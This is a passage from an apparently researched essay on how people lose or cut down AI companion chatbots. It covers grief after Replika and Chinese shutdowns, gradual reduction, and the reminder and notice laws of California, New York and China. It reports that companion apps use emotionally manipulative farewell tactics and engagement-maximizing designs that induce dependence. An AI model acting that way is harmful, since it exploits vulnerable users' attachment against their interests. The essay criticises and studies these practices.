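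The reaction to GPT-5 may have been smaller because OpenAI had announced the model in advance, while Replika had given no notice. It could equally have been smaller because ChatGPT, unlike Replika, isn't built for intimacy. Telling people that a new model is coming also isn't the same as giving them time to part with the old one.

### Reducing use gradually

These studies show that an abrupt change can hurt attached users, but not that a gradual one hurts less. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned attached users to one or the other. China nearly provided a natural comparison in July 2026, when new rules on human-like AI took effect. Alibaba's Qwen shut its companion feature immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave people three months to move their characters to a sister app, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). A survey comparing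 the two groups of users would have been valuable.

One Doubao user's experience shows why someone might need to stop using a chatbot and why removing it may not make them stop. Chen had modeled a chatbot on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. When the shutdown came, she moved her data to the sister app and paid for a new version of him elsewhere. She would still gladly pay to have the original back.

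Three months' notice might also prolong distress. In Kirk's trial, sadness rose mostly in the last week before people lost access, and saying goodbye made some of them feel worse. Notice that long seems worth giving mainly if people can use the time for something, such as saving conversations, saying goodbye or arranging to see someone.

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how online communities of companion users discuss such losses, and found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending. According to a forum summary, its proposals include advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode", chat histories that people can read and keep, and a review of the psychological impact before major updates. These proposals are sensible but untested.

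De Freitas and colleagues argue that people grieve because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual. If so, a developer that wants to help someone cut down should reduce how often the person talks to the chatbot before changing its personality. The widower went from seven evenings a week to four with an assistant that sounded the same throughout. If the developer had secretly made it a little colder each week, he might have felt that another friend was losing interest. He should know about any reduction, agree to it and be able to reverse it.

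### What the law requires

California, New York and China all require reminders during long sessions with companion chatbots.

| Law | Who must get the notice | When | What it must tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every 3 hours of continuing interaction | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
| New York, section 1702 | All users | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every 3 hours | That they are not communicating with a human |
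| China, Article 18 | All users | Every 2 hours of continuous use | To watch how long they are using the service |
| China, Article 18 | Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction | When the provider notices the signs | That the content comes from an AI |

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may well cover a general assistant that people also use for company. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as of July 2025, describes an earlier draft that would have required operators to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally.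 The final law does not include this requirement.

New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), doesn't mention breaks. State lawmaker Alex Bores explained the reasoning behind the rule to Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and a reminder interrupts that process. A trial could test this claim about how attachment forms. If people already know they are talking to an AI, any benefit must come from the interruption, and three hours is a long time to wait for it.

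China's rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, go much further. The final text is available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or question-answering tools without such interaction. Article 10 in effect regulates the engagement target itself, because it forbids providers to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. Under Article 19, a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation. This would rule out most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas's team found in companion apps. Article 20 requires advance notice before a service closes, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible.

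China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services require a two-hour reminder for all users, and set a separate duty for users who show signs of dependence. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), instead presents the reminder as required only for users with signs of dependence. For minors, the rules ban virtual partners and relatives and require a special mode with options such as time limits.

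The regulations do not ban companions for adults, and they encourage companionship services for the elderly. Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expected them to move companies away from excessive engagement and towards healthier designs. But ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services instead. It quotes one woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. The fines are small for companies of this size, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a service to stop. Because the ban on inducing dependence is vague, closing a service may have been safer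 than redesigning it.

There is little evidence for either time threshold, and no trial seems to have compared reminders after two hours, three hours and some shorter period. Both limits are far above ordinary use. The average participant in Fang's trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over four weeks. Among the young adults in Milton's survey, feeling dependent was associated much more with frequent use than with long sessions. Another former Doubao user told Sixth Tone that she used to chat for more than five hours a day, often while walking home or on her way to a café. If she never chatted for two hours without a pause, she would have received no time reminders under any of these laws.

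The companies that now have to send the reminders could provide better evidence, but California doesn't require them to. From July 2027, operators there must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what their protocols on suicide are. The law limits the report to that information, so it won't show whether users took a break when told to.
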